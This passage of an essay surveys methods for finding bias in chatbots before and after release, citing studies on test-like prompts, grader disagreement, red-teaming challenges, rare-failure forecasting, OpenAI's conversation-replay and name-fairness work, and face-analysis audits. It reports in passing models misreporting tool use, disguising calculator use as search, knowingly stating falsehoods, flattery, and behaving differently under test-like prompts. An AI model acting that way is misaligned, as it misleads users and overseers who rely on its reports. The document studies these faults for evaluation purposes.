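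Advocates of broad release can fairly say that good tests require knowledge of how people use chatbots. Lum and colleagues had little public data on this, and they call for more. They chose bedtime stories partly because journalists had written about parents using chatbots for them. But they didn't need to release a model to write their tasks, and a developer could run the same tasks on an unreleased one. The study they consider closest to their ideal, a test based on realistic use and real harm, is a 2023 paper by Wan and colleagues on gender bias in recommendation letters written by language models. So outsiders thought of a test very like the job reference example without a developer's usage records.

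Bias in one realistic task largely failed to predict bias in another, which is a more awkward result for anyone relying on tests. If bias in bedtime stories is a poor guide to bias in customer sketches, it is probably a poor guide to bias in job references too. The developer therefore has to test job references, performance reviews and letters to landlords separately. It needs a long list of uses, but it can get much of that list from users of an older model, or by asking people such as personnel managers what they would use a chatbot for.

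### How wording and scoring change the result

Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open-weight models prompts about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". They wrote up to four versions of each prompt, varying whether it mentioned gender and whether it told the model to answer. In one task, the plainest version has the model complete a sentence about the word that comes to mind on hearing of the feature, while the most test-like version asks which "gendered pronoun" comes to mind.

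Gao and Kreiss measured the shift between two versions by adding the sizes of the changes in the three probabilities and halving the total. For example, if "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 20% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the shift is 0.3. The average shift was about 0.5 for most models but much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. The test-like prompts consistently made "he" less likely and "they" more likely, but their effect on "she" varied between models. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores changed and in some cases reversed direction.

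Part of this shift may occur simply because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for the first word that comes to mind. Gao and Kreiss think the shift could occur just because bias tests look different from ordinary writing in the training data, and they don't claim that the models know when they are being tested. Either way, the risk for a developer is that a model writes fairer references when the prompt mentions gender equality than when a manager pastes in some notes about Danielle. The developer can reduce that risk before release by writing tests that look like ordinary requests.

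Then somebody has to score the answers. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked five models using three common methods, and took care to use the same list of nationalities in each:

- They gave the models multiple-choice questions that tempt them to guess from stereotypes, and counted correct answers.
- They asked loaded questions, such as why men are bad with children, and had another language model grade the replies for bias.
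- They changed only the nationality or gender in a prompt and used software to compare how positive the resulting texts were. This is a form of counterfactual test.

The models' rankings differed widely between tests. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last in the multiple-choice test, second when a model did the grading and third in the comparison of tone. On gender, Google's Flan-T5-XL came first when a model did the grading and last in the comparison of tone.

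Individual answers show how this happens. One multiple-choice question describes a British friend who was rude to everyone at a party, and asks who is a rude guest. Llama declined to say, which counted as an error, though refusing to judge someone's character from one evening is hardly prejudiced. In another case the grader, which was one of the five models being ranked, rated replies to a question about why men are obsessed with sports. It gave Flan's "They are competitive" 7 out of 10, a pass, but gave 5 to a longer Llama reply about history, culture and psychology, which therefore counted as biased.

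Berrayana and colleagues studied only five models, none among the most capable of the time, and compared the rankings by eye. But many tests lack strong evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which slightly fewer than half came with no argument or data to show this.

Releasing the model would not solve the scoring problem, because applying the same three methods to real conversations could also produce three different rankings. Real use can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a grader, such as whether the applicant got the job, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns that.

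### Recruited testers

People who know a language and culture well can notice slights that an automatic grader misses. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited such people for the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge, held in late 2024 and reported in 2025. The main event brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries. They tested four models for cultural bias in English and in their own languages, and got biased answers in both, including stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and nationality.

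The public already had access to these models, so the exercise can't show that testers would have found the biases before ordinary users did, and nobody compared the two groups. But a developer could give 54 people access to almost any model, even if it tightly restricted everyone else's access.

An earlier exercise, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, was much larger and less focused. There, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. The conversations covered 21 topics, including security, misinformation and human rights, so bias was only one concern among many. Participants averaged about eight conversations each, enough to find examples of a fault but not to study any one task closely.

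Neither exercise can measure how often a fault occurs in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to produce faults. A developer needs a sample of typical requests to measure that. If the fault is rare, the developer needs either a very large sample or a way to forecast the fault's frequency from a small one.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to make such forecasts. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. If a tester sends each request once and sees nothing wrong, she can't tell a safe request from one that fails once in 10,000 attempts. Their method uses that hidden difference:

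1. Collect a sample of requests, perhaps 1,000, of the kind that users will send after release.
2. Estimate the probability of a bad answer to each one. This can mean sending the request many times, or calculating directly how likely the model is to produce a particular bad answer.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities.
4. Find how the probability for the worst request rises as the number of requests grows.
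5. Extend that trend to the number of requests expected after release.

The fourth step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert p, the probability of a bad answer to a request, into the score −log(−log p). They argue that the score of the worst request should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample.

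Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁸ chance (one in 100 million) of a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance (one in 10,000). The tenfold increase in requests has halved the exponent from −8 to −4. If the straight-line trend holds, each further tenfold increase will halve it again, so the worst of 10,000 requests will have a 10⁻² chance (one in 100), and the worst of 100,000 a one-in-ten chance. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

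Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they predicted the worst probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Some misses were very large, so the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of extrapolating from the worst ones, had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

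Most of these forecasts estimated the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5. They had similar success with multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown. They did not test any form of bias.

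The method would suit a fault that is visible in a single answer, such as a chatbot falsely accusing someone of theft. It is less suitable for the biased references, which a developer can detect with a counterfactual test, without extrapolation.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test requests come from the same mix as requests after release, and they didn't study what happens when users change their behaviour. They suggest taking test requests from past usage or from a small trial with users, which gives an advantage to a developer with a popular older model.

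### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has built a testing method on that advantage. Williams, Raymond and Carroll published an early version in December 2025, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next answer. A grading model then counts how often 20 kinds of fault occur. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers grade a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

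The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of a fault's real rate. The researchers also compared replay with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the rate of a fault changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing tests did so in seven.

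The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were uneven, as these examples show. The figures are faults per 100,000 answers.

| Fault | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Knowingly stating false facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

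Replay accurately predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools three times as often as its predecessor. It was much less accurate on what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay wrongly predicted that this behavior would become less common, and its forecast of the rate was 21 times too low.

Across all 20 faults, Williams and colleagues could not show that replay was better than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model. Replay's predictions were closer for 11 faults, but slightly worse on the average score they chose in advance. Many of the rates had barely changed, which made the assumption hard to beat. Replay was more useful for faults whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs warning of.

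The timing also weakens the result a little. OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, or recorded in advance. The researchers did file forecasts before the release in March 2026, but in April they replaced them with forecasts from an improved version of the system. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, though nobody on the team had looked at the results. The original forecasts had not beaten either the difficult prompts or the simple assumption by a statistically significant margin.

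### How well old conversations stand in for new ones

Williams and colleagues tested whether replay fails because people use a new model differently from the old one, as advocates of broad release might expect. They had GPT-5.4 answer both old conversations and conversations that users had since held with GPT-5.4 itself, and the difference was fairly small. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay system didn't work exactly like the live one. Without that problem, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Old conversations were therefore a good substitute for new ones for these models. But the models were closely related and had much the same features, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden change in what a model can do.

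Replay can also find faults that nobody has defined yet. The researchers had a model search the replayed conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it often. However, they ran the search after the release, and calculator hacking is only one fault, and a fairly common one. In 2025 OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o after standard tests showed no problem, so a search that doesn't depend on a fixed list of faults would be valuable if it works before release.

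Another advantage is that replayed conversations don't look like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was at least 98.9%. Replaying conversations therefore largely avoids the problem that Gao and Kreiss found with test-like prompts.

None of the 20 faults is bias in the sense of treating groups differently. The closest is hateful content, meaning abuse or demeaning statements about groups such as ethnic minorities. A reference that calls Danielle "pleasant" would not count as hateful. But OpenAI points out that replay could measure any property of a model's answers. A developer could use managers' real requests for references in counterfactual tests of the unreleased model, much as OpenAI has compared ChatGPT's answers to users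 with different names.

But OpenAI's sample would miss many of those managers, because it left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A manager who writes references at work may well have a business account, and may attach the notes as a file. OpenAI also says replay can't be expected to measure faults that happen less than once in 200,000 messages.

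Systems that act through other software are harder to test this way, because an unreleased model that can send real emails or change real records during a test could do the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the software's responses. When they gave that model enough background, such as a copy of the relevant code, a third model could no longer tell the imitated responses from real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar method for customer-service agents, in which simulated customers can hold 100 conversations in under ten minutes. These tests exposed faulty calls to other software before customers encountered them, but could not show what the agents would do to real records, so the developers still checked the agents in live use.

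Outsiders can use replay too, with less accurate results. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have more of a given fault, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI suspects that people who volunteered their conversations avoided sensitive subjects, which would matter for references because they contain private details about somebody else.

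### What replay owes to earlier releases

Replay lets a developer learn from real use without releasing the new model, but only if many people have already used an older one. Anthropic could hold back Mythos Preview and still replay conversations with its public Claude models, as far as its privacy terms allow. A company that had only ever served 50 software firms could replay only their requests, and probably very few of those would involve job references. How much restricting access hinders the search for faults therefore depends on whether the developer restricts one model or all of them.

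The effect of restricting access also depends on how long the restriction lasts. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan, who also worked on the replay method, writes that some unforeseen failures inevitably appear only in real use. This is most likely when a model can do something its predecessors could not. Suppose a new model can interview job applicants by video. Old conversations may contain thousands of requests for interview questions but no interviews, so replaying them can't show whether the model interrupts women more often than men. The developer would have to recruit people for trial interviews or wait for employers to start using the model.

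## Measurements of bias and other faults in live use

OpenAI had used real requests to look for bias before it developed its replay method. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), its researchers had six models answer messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, as if the users had different names. They compared two genders and four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white) across millions of exchanges, and they describe their study as the first large-scale study of fairness based on real chats.

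"First-person" fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot. In the job reference example, that person is the manager. If he is called Paul, the researchers ask whether ChatGPT would have written something different for a manager called Paula, with Danielle's name unchanged. They chose this kind of fairness because most earlier work had covered decisions about other people, such as loan applicants, whereas people use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can also store a user's name and use it in later conversations. At the time, it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

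### How the researchers compared answers

For each comparison, they went through the same steps:

1. Take the first message of a real conversation. (Later messages are no use, because the user wrote them in reply to answers that would now be different.)
2. Have the model answer it with a woman's name in its memory, and again with a man's.
3. Show both answers to GPT-4o, without saying which user got which. Ask whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round.
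4. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position.
5. Subtract the rate of reverse stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes.

The researchers had to hide the names from the grader, GPT-4o. When they included the name that went with each answer, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names.

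The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. One of the researchers' examples is the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", from a public collection of chats. "Ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. With the name Ashley in its memory, ChatGPT suggested education projects 48% of the time and engineering projects 52%. For Anthony, the figures were 5% and 95%.

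Suppose the grader sees a harmful stereotype whenever the woman gets education projects and the man gets engineering projects. If the researchers draw one answer at random for each user, the probabilities are:

- Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering: 0.48 × 0.95 = 0.456
- Ashley gets engineering and Anthony gets education: 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026
- Net score: 0.456 − 0.026 = 0.43

The net score equals 0.48 − 0.05, the difference between the two users' shares of education answers. The same is true for any shares a and b, because a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b. If both users got education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would fit the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it, so the score would be zero.

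Neither user could discover this alone. Ashley would see education projects about half the time, and if she were an engineer, she would probably conclude that ChatGPT had misunderstood the abbreviation.

The full version of the paper, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues' *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), adds that the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", with both users getting education projects 5% of the time. A tester who tried only the second wording would have missed the difference. Real users supply many more wordings than a tester is likely to write, which is a reason to study usage data, although a tester could also have a language model rephrase each request a hundred times.

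### How often stereotypes appeared

In a random sample of English requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. Rates varied much more between tasks and were highest for stories. The researchers point out that open-ended tasks like story writing give a model the most freedom. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the six models, scored above 2% on stories, while the other five averaged below 1% on every task.

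OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), gives rates of around 0.1% overall and up to about 1% in some domains on older models. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT discrimina por raza y género* (2025) likewise gives a range from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100 at worst. But a domain is a group of tasks, such as entertainment or employment, and the rate for one task can be much higher than the domain's average. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate for stories was more than twice the one in 100 given as the worst case.

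MIT Technology Review also warned that even these small percentages matter because about 200 million people were using ChatGPT every week. If ChatGPT had 100 million conversations a day, the invented figure used in the earlier calculations, it would have the user's name in about 15 million of them. At a net rate of 0.1%, the name would shift the answer towards a stereotype roughly 15,000 times a day.

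Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of requests, but far fewer than ChatGPT receives. For GPT-4o mini, reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes, so a net rate of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 0.11% of pairs that fit the stereotype and 0.01% that reverse it. With the same conventions as before (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), the number of requests needed is about

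n = 7.84 × (0.0011 + 0.0001) / 0.001² ≈ 9,400

A developer whose chosen partners hold 200,000 conversations a week would collect that many in about eight hours.

This is possible only because the researchers handled refusals separately. A chatbot sometimes refuses a request at random, and GPT-4o tended to label a pair of responses biased whenever one user got an answer and the other didn't. If the chatbot refused 1% of requests at random, about 2% of pairs would contain exactly one refusal. If GPT-4o labeled all of those pairs biased, the refusals would cancel out on average but raise the number of requests needed to about 165,000.

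Studying a single task is also harder. Suppose one conversation in a thousand asks for a recommendation letter. Collecting 9,400 such requests would take 9.4 million conversations. The developer with the broad release would have that many in a little over two hours, while the one with chosen partners would need 47 weeks. The second developer would do better to recruit managers and ask them to write requests.

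### Differences that nobody had listed

The researchers also checked whether people with some names got worse answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random requests for accuracy, clarity, completeness and six other qualities. Average ratings for men's and women's names differed by less than 0.1%, and the largest difference between racial groups was 0.15%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

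Then they looked for differences they hadn't thought of in advance. They showed GPT-4o seven requests at a time, each with one answer for a woman's name and one for a man's, and asked what consistent differences it noticed. After many rounds, they merged the suggestions into a list of questions such as "Which model uses simpler language?" and had GPT-4o answer each question for every pair. They kept only differences that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions, since checking a hundred possible differences will turn up a few by luck.

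Across 100,000 requests, GPT-4o rated the answers to women as the simpler explanations 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It rated the answers to men as using more technical terms, also about 53% of the time. Career advice was friendlier in tone for women and more professional for men.

These differences are too small for any user to notice. Without the correction for multiple questions, it would take about 2,200 pairs to detect a split of 53% to 47%, and about 31,000 to detect the split of 50.8% to 49.2% that the researchers found for some features. The evidence for the differences is also weak because people who judged a sample of the same answers agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features such as simple language. It is unclear whether GPT-4o detected subtle differences that people missed or reported differences that weren't there.

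Still, this part of the study addresses the most persuasive argument for broad release, that users reveal faults nobody thought to test for. A developer can search for unknown differences by computer if it has a varied set of requests, but someone must decide which differences matter. In stories, for example, women's names led to more female main characters, which some users might like and others might not.

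Varied requests also show which tasks to test. Eloundou and colleagues compare their approach with later work at Anthropic, in which Tamkin and colleagues analysed how people use Claude. Their system, Clio, groups and summarises conversations. The Anthropic study wasn't about bias, but a tester could learn from such a summary that people use Claude to write job references, which would then be worth checking.

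### Whether people agree with the grader

The reported rates all depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as a harmful stereotype. To check that judgement, the researchers recruited people from 48 countries where English is a primary language. For each comparison, they took about 50 pairs of answers and had 40 people judge each pair. The table shows the correlation between the average human judgement and GPT-4o's, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how often the two agreed on the direction of the stereotype.

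| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

GPT-4o was therefore a good substitute for people on gender but a poor one on Hispanic names. It generally gave lower scores for racial stereotypes than for gender stereotypes, but that could be partly because it missed some racial stereotypes, so Eloundou and colleagues advise less confidence in the racial results.

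They also tried graders from other companies and concluded that none agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That is true for gender, but for Hispanic names Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had a correlation of 0.69, about twice GPT-4o's. With only about 50 pairs, the difference could be smaller than it looks. Even so, a developer measuring this kind of bias would have good reason to try several graders, and more traffic would not help it decide which one to trust.

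### What a change of name can't show

Some biases would score zero in this study, however common they were. If ChatGPT made every nurse in its stories a woman and every engineer a man, users named Ashley and Anthony would both get stereotyped stories, and the researchers would find no difference between them. Lum and colleagues' test, which counted pronouns in stories about different occupations, could detect that bias but would miss one that depends on the user's name. A low rate on one test is therefore poor evidence about the kind of bias the other measures.

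The bias against Danielle can go undetected in the same way. Recommendation letters and performance reviews were among the 66 tasks, and the letters ChatGPT wrote for users with women's names sounded slightly more personal. But if ChatGPT gave Danielle a weaker reference than Daniel regardless of who their manager was, changing the manager's name would not reveal it. The developer would have to change the employee's name in the notes. It could do this with the same real requests, so the obstacle is the choice of comparison rather than a lack of data.

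Users also give clues about themselves other than their names. People from different groups write in different styles and ask about different subjects, and replacing Anthony with Ashley doesn't change either. Eloundou and colleagues cite work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users described as having weaker English or less education. This is consistent with the finding that answers are equally good for all names, because the researchers kept the wording of each request the same. If people who write in a second language get worse answers, a name test on their requests would show equally bad answers for both names.

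The researchers also tried a few profiles without names. These described a user in Canada who was, for example, a woman, a Muslim or hard of hearing. Of these, the profile of a woman produced by far the most stereotypes, but it produced fewer than women's names did, even though the two methods ranked 12 tasks in almost the same order. So a test that states the user's gender may underestimate the bias that users experience when the chatbot is given only their name. Gao and Kreiss found something similar with prompts that mentioned gender explicitly.

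### Old requests and new models

The requests came from subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid service, between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. Four of the six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini) came out later in 2024. OpenAI therefore had what it needed to test those four before anyone outside the company had used them. It has since made the method part of its standard evaluations and plans to use the results in decisions about deployment.

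The researchers also ran the test on unfinished versions of four of the models, which had completed the first stage of training but not the later reinforcement learning that teaches a chatbot to give answers people prefer. On 19 selected tasks, the finished models had much less gender bias. To compare the scores, the researchers fitted a straight line through each model's results, and the slope shows roughly how much of the earlier bias remained.

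| Model | Share of earlier bias remaining |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% |

One example is the message "What is 44:4". The unfinished GPT-4o mini's reply to Melissa described this as a ratio of adults to infants, while its reply to Anthony related it to chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

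A single pair of answers proves nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that measures other than reinforcement learning may have contributed to the improvement. But the comparison shows that a developer can measure bias during training and see which stage reduces it, without releasing any of the intermediate versions.

It is less clear how far public use contributed to the repair. Reinforcement learning often relies on human feedback, which can come from paid raters or from users. The improvement happened before OpenAI published any measurement of name bias, so it can't be a response to this study. The fall in bias from GPT-3.5 Turbo to later models also doesn't show that OpenAI noticed biased stories in users' conversations and corrected them, since better training for other purposes could have had the same effect. To establish that use led to repair, someone would have to show that a finding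 from the conversations caused a change in training that reduced the bias.

Like replay, the method needs realistic requests, which OpenAI had from its earlier releases. A newer company could start with two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the researchers used for the examples they published and showed to human raters. When the researchers plotted requests by similarity of meaning, the public collections overlapped considerably with private ChatGPT conversations. The overlap is encouraging, but requests on similar subjects may still lead to different amounts of bias.

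Requests written for tests resembled real chats much less. The researchers mixed 18,900 real chats with as many test prompts about decisions such as loans and housing, and a standard classifier separated them almost perfectly. But the test prompts were variations on only 70 scenarios, an average of 270 each, which would make them easy to pick out whatever their subject. They also came from a study of decisions about people, and nobody had intended them to represent ordinary chats. The result is therefore weak evidence that testers imagine the wrong tasks, as advocates of broad release could argue.

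### Political bias in ordinary traffic

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses in a representative sample of live traffic showed any sign of political bias. Political slant does not always disadvantage a group of people, so it only loosely fits the usual definition of bias, but the estimate is one of the few published rates for live use.

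The company explains the low rate partly by how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The rate among responses about politics could therefore be much higher. If one response in 100 concerned politics, and all the bias occurred in those responses, an overall rate of just under 0.01% would mean bias in nearly 1% of them. If only one in 1,000 concerned politics, the rate among them would be nearly 10%. A person who uses ChatGPT mainly to discuss politics would learn little from the average for all users.

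To study those conversations more closely, OpenAI wrote its own questions. It chose 100 topics and wrote about five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral version to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
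- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. OpenAI says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, whose highest reported scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so these figures are better for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one model is.

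Strongly worded liberal questions affected the models more than strongly worded conservative ones. This could be a real asymmetry in the models, but the questions differed in more than their politics. On border policy, the strongly worded liberal question was why the country pays for "racist border militarization" while children die, and the conservative one was why it doesn't use the military to make the border safer. These questions involve different facts, so the comparison is less controlled than one in which only a name changes.

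Sampling ordinary traffic and testing with deliberately difficult questions complement each other. If a fault occurs in 0.01% of responses, a developer would have to examine about 30,000 random responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three. With 500 deliberately difficult questions, the developer can learn much sooner what provokes the fault and whether a new model does better. But it needs ordinary traffic, from this model or an earlier one, to measure how often users provoke the fault.

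### Whose conversations count

The conversations a developer studies may not be typical, even if it has many users. The million or so requests in the fairness study were all in English and from paying subscribers, so the results did not reflect the many ChatGPT users who couldn't afford a subscription. The researchers also left out conversations they did not have permission to analyse.

More data of the same kind can't correct this. Suppose that subscribers account for 10% of conversations and that stereotypes appear in 0.1% of theirs but 0.5% of everyone else's. The rate across all conversations is then 0.46%. A million conversations with subscribers would give a very precise estimate of 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of almost five. A much smaller random sample of all conversations would be more accurate.

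Restricting a model to firms would create a similar problem, because people ask for different things at work. For example, a model might produce stereotypes in 2% of stories and 0.05% of other responses. If one in ten requests from the public is for a story, the overall rate is about 0.25%. If software firms ask for a story once in every 1,000 requests, the overall rate for them is about 0.05%. A developer serving only those firms would therefore measure about a fifth as much bias in the same model.

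Measuring each task separately can reveal bias that an overall average hides, but only for tasks that the developer has listed. Eloundou and colleagues could fit only about a third of requests into their 66 tasks. They included the rest in the overall average, but a bad result for a rare task barely changes it. If a task made up 0.1% of requests and a fifth of its answers contained stereotypes, it would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. Broad access would bring such a task into the developer's records, but the developer could still overlook it.

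Restricting an AI system to one country would narrow the range of languages, names and social divisions in the data. But OpenAI's study had much the same limitation even though ChatGPT was available in many countries. For gender, the researchers used the 15 most common women's and 15 most common men's names among people born in the United States since 1960. For race, they used categories familiar to Americans.

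The average for the Asian category can hide bias against one group within it. The category combines Vietnamese, Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Indian names, and only about one in nine of them is recognisably Indian. If 1% of ChatGPT's answers to users with Indian names contained stereotypes, and none of its answers to other Asian users did, the category average would be about 0.1%. Nobody could tell from that figure that one group was getting all of the stereotypes. A few dozen Indian testers who drew up their own list of names would be more likely to find this bias than researchers with another million requests and the same American list.

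## Audits by outsiders and the access they needed

Outsiders have found many of the best-known biases in AI systems by making comparisons that the developers had not made, or had made with too little data. They usually needed only to run their own inputs through the system and read the outputs. But in one important case, they needed records that the public could not have collected by using the system.

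### Face analysis before and after an audit

As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Joy Buolamwini found that face-tracking software didn't detect her face until she put on a white mask. In *Gender Shades* (2018), she and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software for similar failures. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by sex and skin tone. Then they sent the photographs to services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

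IBM's service was wrong about 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Detecting a gap that wide takes only about 15 photographs per group, according to the formula for comparing two error rates. The companies could have found this fault without millions of users, by collecting photographs of darker-skinned women and counting the errors for each group separately, much as NIST does in its tests of face recognition.

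Buolamwini and Gebru used accounts that the companies sold to almost anyone. They had no usage data or access to the models' internals. They also didn't need permission, and a company that picked its own testers might well have passed over a graduate student whose results could embarrass it.

Most audits stop once they have found a fault, but Deborah Raji and Buolamwini checked whether this one had been fixed. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they ran the same photographs through the three services in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. The table shows the percentage of faces that each service got wrong.

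| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Lighter men, 2017 | Lighter men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Megvii | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 |

This is one of very few comparisons that bear on repair as well as discovery. The photographs were the same both times, so an easier sample can't explain the improvement. The results for Amazon and Kairos also give some idea of what companies that no auditor had singled out were selling in 2018.

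But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their services may have been improving too, from an even worse start. Two companies also make a small comparison group, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose at random which companies to audit. The audited companies knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so some of the improvement could be limited to well-lit official portraits. Some might have come with the next version even without an audit. The figures are consistent with the audit having caused the repairs, but I would not claim more than that from five companies.

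Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* did not audit, could read its findings as easily as IBM could. Six months after the paper came out, their services still made about as many mistakes with darker-skinned women as the audited services had made in 2017. Evidence of a fault in competitors' products was evidently not enough to get it fixed in their own. Publicly criticizing a company by name may be more effective, but two companies are too few to establish that.

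IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender classification from its service.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found a bias that changing names would not reveal. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), they gave language models pairs of texts, one in African American English and one in standard American English. A pair might be "she be working late" and "she is usually working late". Neither text mentioned race. The researchers prompted the models to describe a person who says such things, and compared the probabilities they assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

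The models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than those people had associated with African Americans in any published experiment, including experiments from the 1930s. The same models were much more positive when asked directly about African Americans. A developer who tested them only with direct questions could have concluded that training had removed the prejudice.

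Hofmann and colleagues also had the models make decisions in hypothetical cases. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When the only evidence in a criminal trial was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the other defendants. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

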